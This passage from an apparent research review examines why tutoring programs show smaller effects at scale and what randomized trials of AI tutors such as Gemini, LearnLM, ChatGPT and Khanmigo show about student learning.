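Comparison groups are harder to classify. An experimenter with two classrooms can compare tutoring with no extra help, but a district usually can't. By December 2022, 37 percent of American schools said they offered intensive tutoring and 59 percent offered a lighter kind, according to a national survey that Kraft and colleagues cite. A student in the comparison group of a recent trial may well have had a tutor too. The new program could then teach as much as ever but add little to what students would have learned anyway. If a small study's comparison students got no help, its result correctly measures the gain over no help, which few schools need to know.

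Spillover can also make a large trial understate a program's effect, for example if tutored students disrupt lessons less and their classmates in the comparison group benefit.

### Hours, fidelity and staff

Larger programs plan fewer hours of tutoring per student, which is a real loss. Programs for 100 to 399 students planned an average of 39 hours per student, while those for more than 1,000 planned 27. Students probably received fewer hours than planned because they miss sessions. Education Week (2025) reports that research supports at least three sessions a week and about 50 hours in a semester, but schools struggle to provide this much. Low use is also a problem for AI tutors.

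It is hard to say how much the lost hours reduced the effects. Kraft and colleagues found no consistent relationship between planned hours and effects across their trials. This doesn't show that time is unimportant, because weaker students may get more hours and planned hours are a poor guide to actual ones.

Low fidelity is a separate problem, because a student can attend every session of a badly run program. Sessions may clash with lessons, or the tutor may not know what the class is studying. Most of the trials did not measure these problems. The best evidence comes from studies of districts after the pandemic, where fewer students took part than leaders had planned, and for less time. The few tutoring programs in those districts that raised test scores were small.

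A developer's involvement can also raise the measured effect. A developer who runs or pays for a study may write the test, which can inflate the result. But a developer may also visit schools and fix problems, which helps students learn more. In the English trials that Lortie-Forgues and Inglis collected, the average effect was 0.05 in efficacy trials and 0.01 in effectiveness trials, which usually have less oversight from developers. The extra 0.04 may be a real gain, but a school that later buys the program without the same support shouldn't expect it.

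In principle, skilled staff become scarcer as a program grows. In *Can Technology Facilitate Scale?* (2024), Bhatt, Guryan and colleagues studied tutors who had about 100 hours of training before the school year and a supervisor who watched them every day. Each tutor taught about 24 students. To reach 10,000 students this way, a district would need more than 400 such tutors and enough supervisors to watch them.

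If the tutors recruited later are less able, tutoring really does become less effective as programs grow, but the evidence that this happens is mixed. In Kraft and colleagues' collection, larger programs were slightly more likely to use teachers and teaching assistants as tutors. Nashville hired its own teachers as tutors, filled its posts and got students to attend often, but still found no gain in mathematics.

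### Can a large program keep its effect?

Kraft and colleagues tested how much of the decline known differences between trials could explain. After they controlled for subject, students' ages, kind of test, country, decade and program features such as planned hours and group size, the relationship between program size and effect was about 30 percent weaker. Most of the decline therefore comes from things the trials did not record. Poor implementation and selective publication are both plausible causes, but the data don't show how much each contributes, so it is unclear how much of the decline is a real loss of effect and how much reflects exaggerated results.

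There is some evidence that good design limits how much effects shrink in larger programs. Kraft and colleagues looked separately at tutoring that took place in person during the school day, at least three times a week, for at least 15 hours in total, with a set curriculum and no more than three students per tutor. Across all the trials, the effect was 42 percent smaller in programs for 100 to 399 students than in those for fewer than 100. Among programs with all these features, it was only 18 percent smaller. The gap was narrower for programs with 400 to 999 students, where the effect was 54 percent smaller across all the trials and 44 percent smaller among programs with all the features. Only one program with more than 1,000 students had all the features, so nobody knows whether they would be enough to maintain the effect in a large city.

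The trial by Bhatt and colleagues is an encouraging example involving software. Ninth graders in Chicago and New York had a daily mathematics session in groups of four. Two students worked with a tutor while the other two used ALEKS, software that chooses problems to suit each student and gives hints, and the pairs swapped each day. An earlier version of the tutoring program had given every pair a tutor every day, so the new version needed half as many tutors and cost about 30 percent less.

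Students who were offered a place scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on standardized mathematics tests, and those who took part gained 0.23. The earlier version's effect on participants was only slightly larger, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial included more than 4,000 students over two years, but schools closed before the second year's tests, so the test results cover only the first year. The trial also took place in seven schools with daily supervision, conditions very different from those of an ordinary rollout.

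ALEKS used alone has an average effect of about 0.08 in a meta-analysis that Bhatt and colleagues cite. The software apparently worked well as a partial substitute for a tutor when students would see the tutor again the next day. The trial cannot show how they would have done with the software alone.

In *Can Lighter-Touch Tutoring Programs Benefit Kids Too?*, Schwartz (2026) reports lasting gains from a brief tutoring program built into ordinary lessons. In *High-dosage tutoring was supposed to transform learning. What happened?*, Barnum (2026) finds the latest research sobering but thinks it would be foolish to dismiss tutoring too quickly. That seems right, because an effect of 0.16 would still be a good result for a program with thousands of students.

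### Small effects and imprecise trials

Students' reading scores rise by only about 0.23 standard deviations between fifth and sixth grade, from a year of both schooling and growing up. An effect of 0.06 is about a quarter of that gain, and whether it is worth having depends on the price.

The two-student version of the Chicago tutoring cost about $3,500 per student, so the cheaper version would cost around $2,450 for a gain of 0.23. ASSISTments cost less than $100 per student and produced a gain of 0.10 in North Carolina. That is roughly ten times the gain per dollar, if effects on such different tests are comparable at all. But a school can't get ten times the gain by spending ten times as much on ASSISTments, so a district with many students who are years behind might reasonably pay for the tutors.

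Many large trials are too imprecise to show whether the program worked, which is the more serious objection to reading them as proof of failure. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis calculated how much more likely each trial's result would be if the program worked than if it had no effect. They called a trial uninformative if neither possibility fitted the data at least three times better than the other. By this standard, 40 percent of the trials were uninformative, 38 percent favoured no effect and 23 percent favoured a gain.

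The average trial could reliably detect only effects of 0.21 or more, over three times the average effect. Detecting an effect of 0.04 would take nearly 20,000 students, even if researchers assigned them individually. English trials already cost funders around £500,000 each, and their results are still uncertain.

Lortie-Forgues and Inglis suggest three explanations for the disappointing results. The research behind the programs may have been unreliable, developers may have turned sound research into poor programs, or the programs may work in ways that the trials could not detect. They illustrate the third explanation with a trial of cash incentives meant to motivate students. Its main outcome was scores on a national exam, which depend on many things besides motivation.

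Imprecision is a good reason not to dismiss a particular program after one trial, but a much weaker reason to doubt the low average across programs, because the errors in 141 trials largely cancel out. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average effect is 0.04 to 0.08. Some programs must have done better than that, but the typical effect was far below 0.40.

### The standard deviation is not a fixed unit

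All these comparisons assume that a standard deviation means roughly the same thing in every study. Rossiter, Evans and colleagues tested this assumption in *The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes* (2026), with 197 studies from low- and middle-income countries. They used a skill with a natural unit, the number of words a child can read aloud in a minute. One extra word per minute equalled 0.03 standard deviations in one study and 0.55 in another.

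The reason is the spread of scores. A value of 0.03 per word implies a standard deviation of about 33 words per minute, while 0.55 implies one of less than 2. Where most children cannot read a single word, nearly everyone scores zero, so the spread is tiny and a trivial gain produces a large effect size. An effect size of 0.3 would mean ten more words per minute in the first study and about half a word in the second. The same thing happened in the Navy's fault-repair test.

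Rossiter and colleagues found that converting gains to standard deviations changed the ranking of programs, so a government that funds the program with the largest effect size might not pick the one that teaches children to read the most words. Only 23 percent of the papers reported effects both as raw gains and in standard deviations. Rossiter and colleagues recommend that researchers keep reporting standard deviations but add the raw gain and the spread of scores.

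The problem is probably less severe among American trials that use similar state tests on similar students. It is most severe for researchers' own tests, where one more correct answer could correspond to an effect of anywhere from 0.08 to 0.80. Part of the decline from 0.55 in small studies to 0.14 in large ones may therefore reflect a change in the unit of measurement.

### What should trials be for?

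In *Experimental education research* (2026), Sims, Anders and colleagues, including Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, argued that researchers have been using randomized trials to advise schools on what to buy, which trials do badly. Such advice requires a representative sample, an outcome that matters in students' lives and an estimate precise enough to rank programs. Hardly any trial has all three. The Education Endowment Foundation's trials were no more precise in 2025 than a decade earlier.

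Sims and colleagues think that trials should mainly test theories about how learning works. Such a theory usually predicts only that one group will do better than another, so the exact size of the effect is unimportant and a test closely matched to what was taught is an advantage. They give the example of a handwriting program based on the idea that children who write faster have more attention left for what they are writing. Two large trials found no significant gain in the quality of the children's writing, but the children had not become faster writers either. A small experiment could have shown this first. One laboratory study of mathematics students that they describe cost about £27,000, around a twentieth of the price of a typical large trial.

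For decisions about programs already in wide use, they would rely more on comparisons without random assignment that use governments' existing test records, which can include far more students. Researchers have tested these methods on programs that also had randomized trials. The typical bias was 0.03 standard deviations across 14 English primary school programs and 0.01 across another four.

The first proposal is a persuasive way to avoid expensive failures, because a developer who can't show a gain on a matched test has little reason to expect one on a national exam. But even after a success on the matched test, a school would still need to know how much the program adds to its own results, which it can't learn from a theory.

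The second proposal depends on the size of the effect being measured. A bias of 0.03 is harmless if a program's true effect is 0.20, but it is half the average effect of 0.06 in large trials. It is also nearly as large as the 0.04 estimated for ASSISTments with online training in a matched comparison. Adding students makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias. Another limitation is that the reassuring checks apply to programs that whole schools adopt. Sims and colleagues accept that the bias is considerably harder to control when individual students decide whether to use a program, as they often do with software.

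## 2023 to 2026: controlled experiments with language-model tutors

### Answering the student's own question

Language-model tutors can answer questions their developers did not plan for. *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* (Burns, 2026) puts this first among their advantages over older systems.

In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues reproduce a conversation between a chatbot and a high school student in Taipei who was learning to program in Python. The student had written "1st" instead of "lst", the name of a list, and the chatbot pointed out the typo. The student then asked what another name in the code stood for and how two commands for removing an item differ, and the chatbot answered both questions.

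Another student in Taipei typed "Please tell me the answer", and the chatbot asked what the student had tried so far, because its developers had instructed it to withhold answers. An ordinary chatbot would usually have answered. A trial's result can therefore depend on who starts the conversation and how the software responds when a student asks for the answer, as well as on the comparison group and the test.

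### Six trials with different comparisons

The six best-known trials differ so much in design that their effects can't be ranked. In all of them, students took the final test without AI.

| Trial | Comparison group | Who started the conversation | Length | Final test | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard, physics | Active-learning class | The software, with a set sequence of problems | Single lessons | Local, straight afterwards | Higher scores |
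| Turkey, mathematics | Same practice without AI | The student | Four sessions | Local, after practice | −0.19 unrestricted, −0.01 restricted |
| Nigeria, English | No after-school sessions | The teacher | Six weeks | Local test and the school's regular exam | 0.24 and 0.21 |
| UK, mathematics | Human tutors or written hints | The platform, after a wrong answer | Short chats over two months | The platform's next topic | 66% correct, against 61% and 56% |
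| Sierra Leone, mathematics | Usual lessons | The teacher, with a prepared prompt | Eight weeks | Written by an outside firm | 0.26 |
| Taipei, Python | Same chatbot, fixed order of problems | The student | Five months | The course's certificate exam | 0.15 |

The Harvard trial had one of the most demanding comparison groups. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI tutor with classes in which students spent their time solving and discussing problems. Such classes are harder to outperform than lectures. According to Burns, the developers had put step-by-step solutions into the tutor's instructions, so the trial tested a carefully prepared lesson as well as a language model. Students took the test straight after the lesson, so it didn't measure how much they remembered later.

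The Nigerian trial had a much easier comparison. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) studied 759 secondary school students. Students in the program used Microsoft Copilot in teacher-guided after-school English classes, while the comparison students had no extra classes. The effect therefore combines the chatbot, the teacher and the additional hours of English. Six weeks of after-school English without a chatbot might have produced much of the same gain. The gain of 0.21 on the school's regular exam is still encouraging, because the researchers did not design that exam around the program.

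In the UK trial, Google and the mathematics platform Eedi tested LearnLM, a version of Google's language model trained for teaching. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports on 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five schools. When a student got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform offered either a written hint or a chat with a tutor. In some chats a human tutor wrote every message, and in others LearnLM drafted messages that a human tutor checked before the student saw them.

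The tutors sent 76 percent of LearnLM's drafts with at most two characters changed, and found five factual errors in 3,617 messages. They most often stepped in to adjust the pace, because LearnLM kept questioning students who had already understood and wanted to move on.

Students who had chatted with LearnLM were 5.5 percentage points more likely to answer the first question on the next topic correctly than those who had chatted with a human tutor. The 95 percent interval for this difference runs from −1.4 to 12.4 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The 10-point advantage over written hints is much less likely to be. Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* suggests, based on these results, that AI can be a reliable teaching tool on its own. The trial did not test that, because a qualified tutor checked the model's messages before any student saw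 them.

Tutor CoPilot is an AI tool that suggests replies to human tutors during a chat. In a 2024 trial with 1,000 elementary school students, it raised the share who mastered a topic by 4 percentage points, and by up to 9 among students of weaker tutors, according to Stanford SCALE. Rori is a mathematics chatbot that students in Ghana used for two half-hour sessions a week. *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (2024) describes a trial that randomly assigned five schools to Rori and six to their normal study hall. With only 11 schools, one unusually good school could account for much of any difference between the groups.

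### Gemini in Sierra Leone

The largest of the six trials tested Guided Learning, a setting that makes Google's Gemini chatbot ask questions and mostly avoid giving solutions. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM team and the education group Fab AI, reports on the trial, which included 1,763 students in 48 seventh- and eighth-grade classrooms at 12 schools. A lottery within each school and grade determined which classrooms would use Gemini for two of their four weekly mathematics lessons.

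Students used Gemini as part of a structured lesson. Teachers set the aims of each lesson and wrote the first prompt for students to type. Students then worked in pairs at one device, one typing and the other taking notes, and the lesson ended with a class discussion. A field worker at each school charged the devices and fixed problems. All the teachers, including those in the comparison classrooms, had the same day of training, so training alone can't explain the difference. But the comparison classrooms did not get the pair work, the lesson structure or the tablets, so the trial can't separate the effects of these from Gemini's.

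The researchers registered their plans before the trial began, and an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and scored the test. Half of the test questions covered topics from the weeks of the trial, and the rest covered broader mathematics. The test was therefore more independent than most in this field, but closer to the lessons than a national exam would be.

Among the 1,423 students who took the test both before and after, the estimated effect was 0.258, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.027 to 0.488. The classrooms with Gemini started about 0.17 standard deviations behind, and the estimate adjusts for that. Without the adjustment, it was 0.216 and not statistically significant. Adjusting for earlier scores is normal and was right here, but a result that depends on it is less secure than the adjusted estimate alone suggests.

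The gain was also very uneven, with an effect of about 0.35 in eighth grade and −0.08 in seventh. The reported margin of error for seventh grade is tiny, but there were only 16 classrooms, and the usual formula tends to understate the error with so few. The safest reading is probably that seventh graders did not gain. Students who started with stronger mathematics gained more, which the researchers say is the opposite of what they want.

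Students used the tutor for about 15 hours on average, more than the 12 the researchers had asked for, and 69 percent reached 12 hours. The researchers had expected far less, since voluntary use of new educational tools is often around 5 percent, but here students used the tutor as part of their timetable. In the first week, a quarter of all messages came from conversations in which students mainly wanted solutions. By late November that share had fallen to 1 percent, although Google used another Gemini model to classify the conversations.

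Google translates the effect into 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra learning, which implies that students normally gain 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations a year. Chung and colleagues assume that students in Taiwan gain 0.20 to 0.30 a year, so they translate their effect of 0.15 into six to nine months. At Google's rate, the same effect would equal up to a year of learning.

### Choosing the next problem in Taipei

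The Taipei trial tested how software should choose practice problems, which VanLehn calls the outer loop. One group got a fixed sequence from easy to hard. For the other, the software chose the difficulty of each new problem. That was the only difference between the groups. Both had the same lessons and the same chatbot, so the trial did not measure the chatbot's effect.

Cognitive Tutor's method of estimating what a student knows would have worked badly here because it counts each attempt as right or wrong, and beginners' code nearly always fails the first time, often because of a typo. Its estimates would have shown no student mastering anything. Chung and colleagues instead had a language model read the students' attempts and chats and judge how many serious attempts they had made and whether they were asking for explanations or just for answers. The software used these judgments to estimate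 each student's starting level, learning speed and likely ceiling. It then simulated many possible sequences of problems and picked the first problem of the most promising sequence.

After five months, students took a written exam in person without devices, and graders from outside the project marked it. The group with personalized problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher. Both groups had a chatbot, so this difference measures the effect of personalizing the problems, not the effect of the chatbot itself.

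The students with personalized problems spent longer on them but completed no more than the other students did, and the researchers think this extra engagement explains nearly all of the gain. That is plausible, but the time students spent was not randomly assigned. Beginners gained 0.215, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing (0.008). Judging from the reported p-values, a difference this large would arise by chance about 13 percent of the time, so the evidence that beginners benefit more is suggestive at best.

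The Hechinger Report notes that the students were volunteers. The results include only 770 of the 1,047 who joined, mainly because the researchers had decided in advance to exclude students who dropped out or cheated. The two groups lost similar numbers of students. The result is good evidence about motivated students who finish a course, but weaker evidence about a typical class.

### Performance with a tool is not learning

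*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) assigned classes of high school students in Turkey to practise mathematics with ordinary GPT-4, with a version that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld answers, or without AI. Students with ordinary GPT-4 solved more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 0.19 standard deviations lower (about five points out of 100) on the exam that followed, which they took without AI. Students with the restricted version scored about the same on the exam as those who had practised without AI, so the restrictions prevented the harm but practising with the AI did not raise scores.

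Practice scores can rise while learning falls because the tool may supply the steps that a student was supposed to learn by practising.

Other experiments show that AI can improve students' performance while they use it much more than it improves their learning. Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023) taught programming to 69 children aged 10 to 17, some of whom had an AI that wrote code. During training, those with the AI did better by 1.67 standard deviations, one of the largest effects in this literature. On an unaided test straight afterwards, they scored 0.05 standard deviations lower than the others. A week later, they were ahead by 0.41 on one kind of task, but with so few children this was only marginally significant. Bassner and colleagues (2026) gave university students a 90-minute Java exercise. Those with ChatGPT or a specially designed AI tutor did better on the exercise, but neither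 group learned more than students without AI.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale in the Eedi trial. When students retried a question straight after getting help, 93 percent of those who had chatted with LearnLM got it right, compared with 65 percent of those who had read a hint. The gap shrank from 28 percentage points on the retry to 10 on the next topic. Both gaps are real, but reporting only the retry would have made LearnLM's advantage over hints look nearly three times as large as it was on the next topic.

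Many of these trials used models that are now well out of date, such as GPT-4 in the Turkish trial. Better models make fewer mistakes in their explanations, which should help students who ask for explanations. They are also better at doing students' homework for them, which probably caused the problem in Turkey.

### Ordinary ChatGPT in a timed assignment

Unrestricted AI does not always reduce learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, ran a trial with 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR) and write a 500-word essay on it. Everyone got a short text to read and could search the web. Only students chosen by lottery could also use AI, through a ChatGPT account open on their screens. They decided whether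 to use it and what to ask, and about two-thirds used it.

All the students then took a five-question test without help. About a week later, they came back for a ten-question test and a second essay, again without help. They had not known there would be more tests.

| | Control group | Effect of AI access | Effect size | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test straight afterwards | 56% correct | +7.2 points | 0.28 | 0.04 to 0.53 |
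| Test a week later | 50% correct | +3.9 points | 0.21 | −0.01 to 0.44 |

The gain in percentage points nearly halved over the week, but the effect size fell by only a quarter because scores on the longer test were less spread out. The gain was about a third of a question out of five at first, and about four-tenths of a question out of ten a week later. Both tests were very short, and the later result (p = 0.068) narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance.

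Cheating may have inflated the first result, because students who had been allowed AI while studying were more likely to use forbidden help on the test that followed. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for about a fifth of the gain. When they exclude the rule-breakers, the effect falls to between 0.15 and 0.27, depending on how they identify them. On the test a week later, nobody was caught cheating or admitted to it, so cheating is less likely to have inflated that smaller result.

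The results from the second essay support the test results. Students who had access to AI wrote essays that graders rated 0.34 standard deviations higher than those of students without access. A week later, when everyone wrote without AI, the access group's essays were still rated 0.24 standard deviations higher, although this difference also falls just short of significance (p = 0.083). The access group had spent slightly less of its time writing and slightly more reading and searching.

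#### Students who asked and students who delegated

A research assistant read the ChatGPT conversations and sorted students by whether the AI had mostly explained things, written the essay or done both. This table compares each group with the students who had no AI, in standard deviations:

| What the AI did | Students | Essay with AI | Essay a week later | Test straight afterwards | Test a week later |
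|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained | 46 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Both | 20 | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Wrote the essay | 7 | 1.50 | −0.14 | 0.29 | −0.24 |

The bottom row is an example of assisted performance without learning. Those students handed in by far the best essays but had no advantage a week later. However, there were only seven of them, and they had chosen to use AI that way. When a language model sorted the same conversations, it put 18 students in that group. The table fits the Turkish result well but would be weak evidence on its own.

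Experiments that randomly assign students to different kinds of AI use are more convincing. Contractor and Reyes found six, in which researchers steered some students away from copying answers, for example with written advice or a tutor that held back solutions. Steering raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 in four experiments and made no clear difference in the other two. One of those two was Bassner's Java exercise. In the other, written advice led students to paste in fewer questions but did not raise their exam scores.

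These comparisons are between two ways of using AI, so a positive number doesn't mean that students learned more than they would have without AI. For example, the Turkish trial counts as a gain of 0.18 for the restricted tutor, but only because its students avoided the loss that ordinary GPT-4 caused.

Study time may matter as much as the kind of question students ask. At Middlebury, students with and without AI studied for about the same time, because they were sitting in a computer room with little else to do. At home, many would use AI to finish sooner. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues (2026), in which AI users who spent as long on homework as other students did just as well in exams. The losses in exam performance were concentrated among those who finished fastest. The Middlebury result is therefore best read as the effect of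 AI per hour of study, since the experiment didn't test how many hours students with AI would choose to study.

Students who had not been allowed AI also overestimated its benefit. They thought it would have raised their score on the later test by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the actual effect. Students who had been allowed it guessed 3 points, which was close to the actual effect.

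### Pooled estimates and a retraction

The most widely cited estimate of ChatGPT's effect on learning is no longer usable because the paper that reported it was retracted. *The effect of ChatGPT on students' learning performance* (Wang and Fan, 2025) pooled 51 studies and reported an effect of 0.87 on performance, larger than almost any in the older tutoring literature. Other researchers cited it more than 500 times, according to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026).

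The journal has since retracted it. Its *Retraction Note* refers to discrepancies in the analysis, which Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic had pointed out, and states that the editor no longer has confidence in the conclusions. Wang and Fan did not respond to the journal's letters about the retraction.

Even a flawless analysis of those studies would have been a poor guide to what schools should expect. Chung and colleagues found that about 70 percent of the 44 studies that measured performance lasted eight weeks or less. The typical study had around 36 students in each group. Another meta-analysis, which has not been retracted, covered 37 studies from 2022 to 2025 and estimated ChatGPT's average effect on academic achievement at 0.58. The value of that average depends on how the studies tested students. If students could use ChatGPT during a test, the result measures the help they received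 rather than what they learned.

Contractor and Reyes avoided this problem by including only randomized experiments with at least 50 students, an unaided test and a comparison group without AI. Fourteen studies qualified, not counting their own, and the average effect was 0.19, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.29. The Turkish, Nigerian and Sierra Leonean trials qualified, but the Harvard, Eedi and Taipei trials did not because their comparison groups had something else in place of the AI tutor or had the same chatbot.

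The 14 studies also show the familiar pattern by size. These are simple averages of the effects that Contractor and Reyes list, first within each study and then across studies:

| Students in the study | Studies | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 200 | 7 | 0.36 |
| More than 250 | 7 | 0.09 |

Four of the seven small studies were of medical or dental students, and none of the large ones were, so the subject may explain part of the gap. Fourteen studies are also too few for a firm conclusion. But the fall is as steep as the one Kraft and colleagues found for human tutors, and most of the large studies were still fairly short experiments that researchers arranged. So the average of 0.19 is more likely to overestimate than underestimate the effect in ordinary schools.

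## 2024 to 2026: AI tutors in the ordinary school day

In most experiments with AI tutors, a teacher or the software has started the conversation. A school that buys an AI tutor usually just makes it available, and students decide whether to ask it anything. Until recently, there was almost no good evidence on what happens then. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 800 papers available by October 2025. Only 20 had strong causal evidence, and none of those studied students in American schools.

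### Khanmigo in 18 Tennessee middle schools

Khan Academy launched its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in 2023. Khanmigo appears beside the website's practice exercises, where it asks questions and gives hints but withholds answers. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, tested it in Hamilton County, Tennessee, for two school years, from 2024 to 2026. Khan Academy supplied data and advice about its platform but did not design or run the trial.

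The students were below grade level in mathematics and already had a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight. In each school, the researchers used a lottery to choose one or two of the three grades to switch these sessions to Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades kept their usual mix of small-group teaching, worksheets and other practice software. This produced 53 grade-level groups, 28 with the program and 25 without. The outcome was the score on MAP, a mathematics test from the assessment organisation NWEA that the district gives all its students three times a year.

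Putting the software into compulsory sessions got students to practise. Students assigned to the program averaged 30 minutes a week on Khan Academy, about what the company recommends. The timetable allowed more than two hours a week, but schools cancelled sessions or used them for testing and other things. Attendance was 94 percent in both groups, so the program changed what students did in the sessions, not how often they came.

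These are the effects on everyone assigned to the program, in standard deviations, with the intervals that the reported standard errors imply:

| | Effect over a school year | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.09 |
| Second year | 0.08 | 0.00 to 0.16 |
| Both years together | 0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 |

The combined figure just misses the usual threshold for significance. In their main analysis, Oreopoulos and Low treat each school term separately, which gives them more data. They estimate a gain of 1.3 national percentile ranks per term, with a p-value of 0.039, or 0.051 under a method better suited to a trial with only 53 groups. The program probably had a small positive effect.

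As in the RAND trial of Cognitive Tutor, the second year looked better than the first, but here the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.61). If the difference is real, an obvious possible cause is that average practice rose from 5.7 hours to 10.8.

The researchers registered Tennessee's state exam as a second main outcome, but their August 2026 paper does not yet include those results. Khan Academy didn't write the MAP test, but it uses each student's MAP scores to choose exercises in the four areas that MAP covers. The state exam has no such link to the software, so its results will show whether the gain extends beyond the test used to choose students' exercises.

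### How an effect of 0.08 becomes 0.14

Students left the remedial sessions once their scores rose far enough. In the second year, on average, only about 60 percent of the assigned students were in the sessions at any given time. Oreopoulos and Low kept the students who had left in the results because an effective program moves its most responsive students out of remedial teaching. Dropping them would have left the students who improved least and made the program look less effective than it was.

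Keeping them dilutes the effect, since they were no longer getting the program. If all of the gain came from students while they were in the sessions, the effect of a full year of participation is

0.084 / 0.6 = 0.14

This is the usual conversion from an intention-to-treat effect to an effect on participants, but 0.14 is too high if students who left kept some of what they learned. A student who practised in the autumn, improved and left at Christmas may still be ahead in May, in which case students like her account for part of the 0.084. The division also widens the interval to roughly 0.01 to 0.28, so the 0.14 is no stronger as evidence than the 0.084.

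Khan Academy's founder still prefers the 0.14 figure. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan describes it as a comparison of students who stayed in the sessions for the whole second year, but the researchers did not calculate it that way. When they restricted the sample to students still in the sessions, the effect per term was 0.039, compared with 0.040 for all students. The restricted comparison is biased against the program, as explained above, but it does not support the larger figure.

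A district deciding whether to adopt the program should use the effect estimate of 0.06 to 0.08, because its students will leave remedial sessions too. The license costs about $15 per student per year, so even an effect that small could be worth the money.

### What the trial can show about the AI

No group in the trial used Khan Academy without Khanmigo. In 14 of the 18 schools, the comparison students used other practice software, including IXL and Zearn. Khan is right that this is a harder comparison than no software. But the two groups differed in how the software chose exercises, how consistently classes used it, and whether students had an AI tutor, so the trial measures the whole package against what the schools were already doing.

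Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, concludes that the tutor "didn't add anything", but the trial can't establish whether that is true.

Oreopoulos and Low address the question indirectly by asking how much the same amount of practice would have achieved without AI. Their benchmark is a study of more than 200,000 students by researchers at Stanford, Toronto and Khan Academy. Khan Academy's *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms* explains that teachers and schools largely determine how much students practise, so a simple comparison of heavy and light users could mistake good teaching for an effect of the software. The researchers instead compared changes in use over three years with changes in scores. Stanford University (2026) reports that they found measurable gains from just a few hours of practice a year.

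The average gain was 0.0047 standard deviations per hour, rising to 0.0086 in the classrooms that turned practice into mastered skills most efficiently. For the 10.8 hours that the Tennessee students averaged in the second year, those rates predict

10.8 × 0.0047 = 0.05

10.8 × 0.0086 = 0.09

The measured effect of 0.084 falls between them, so practice alone could account for all of it. But the standard error was 0.041, so a contribution of 0.03 from the tutor would fit equally well. The benchmark study found smaller gains per hour among weaker students, like those in Tennessee, so the tutor's contribution could be slightly larger.

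Oreopoulos and Low also compared the students who had the program with one another. Students who mastered more skills gained more on the test, but chatting more with Khanmigo was not associated with larger gains after controlling for skills mastered. This is weaker evidence against the tutor than it seems, because a good tutor would raise scores mainly by helping students master skills, so holding mastery constant removes most of the benefit the analysis was meant to detect.

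Practice without much conversation can have large effects in some settings. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal (2026), in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, report an experiment in India where supervised sessions raised Khan Academy use from 7.2 to 47.4 minutes a week. Scores rose by almost half a standard deviation over 31 weeks. Students practiced for about 21 extra hours in that time, so the gain per hour was nearly three times the hourly gain in Tennessee. The two rates are only loosely comparable because the students and the alternatives were very different.

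### What students did with the tutor

The most informative part of the Tennessee trial is its record of what students typed. For the trial's second year, Oreopoulos and Low matched messages to exercises for 563 students in 16 schools. They treated each student's work on an exercise as one session and counted clicks on Khanmigo's suggested prompts as messages.

Ninety-six percent of students sent the tutor at least one message, but the median student messaged it on only 33 percent of the days she practised. She used it in 14 percent of her exercise sessions and in 17 percent of those in which she made a mistake, when a tutor should be most useful. When students started a conversation after a mistake, they sent a median of three messages.

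| What the student sent | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A bare answer to one of Khanmigo's questions | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk", a demand for the answer or something similar | 12.6% |
| Something off-task, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

The students sent about 94,000 messages during exercises, an average of 168 each. Of the messages, 14.5 percent were mathematical questions or steps of reasoning, which is about 24 per student in a school year. A typical student sent fewer, because a few heavy users raise the average.

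The first row of the table is hard to interpret because a bare "48" may show that a student is doing the minimum, but it is also a reasonable reply to a tutor that keeps asking questions. The 14.5 percent therefore probably understates how much thinking went on in these conversations, though there were still few of them.

Novelty may explain some of the early use. Among students still in the remedial sessions, weekly practice rose from 42 to 48 minutes during the second year, while the number of chats stayed at about 2.6 a week.

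For most of the trial, students had to click to open the chat. On January 29, 2026, Khan Academy made it open automatically shortly after the page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students sent messages, either overall or after mistakes. Because they compared use before and after the change, a gradual loss of interest could have hidden a small increase. But if the extra click had been the main obstacle, use should have risen sharply. Even with the chat open, students had to decide that they needed help and explain what confused them.

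### Human encouragement for an AI reading tutor

*Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an adult or an older student could persuade elementary school children to use an AI reading tutor, in two randomized trials. Every child had access to the software and scheduled time to use it. Some also had a human tutor, who led a short check-in, encouraged them and fixed technical problems, but did not teach reading. The human tutors were after-school program staff in one district and middle school students in the other.

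| | After-school programs | In-school sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Children with and without a human tutor | 84 and 90 | 36 and 145 |
| Children without a human tutor who ever used the software | 61% | 53% |
| Their average use per week | 2.2 minutes | 5.2 minutes |
| Extra use per week with a human tutor | 1 minute | 4.4 minutes |
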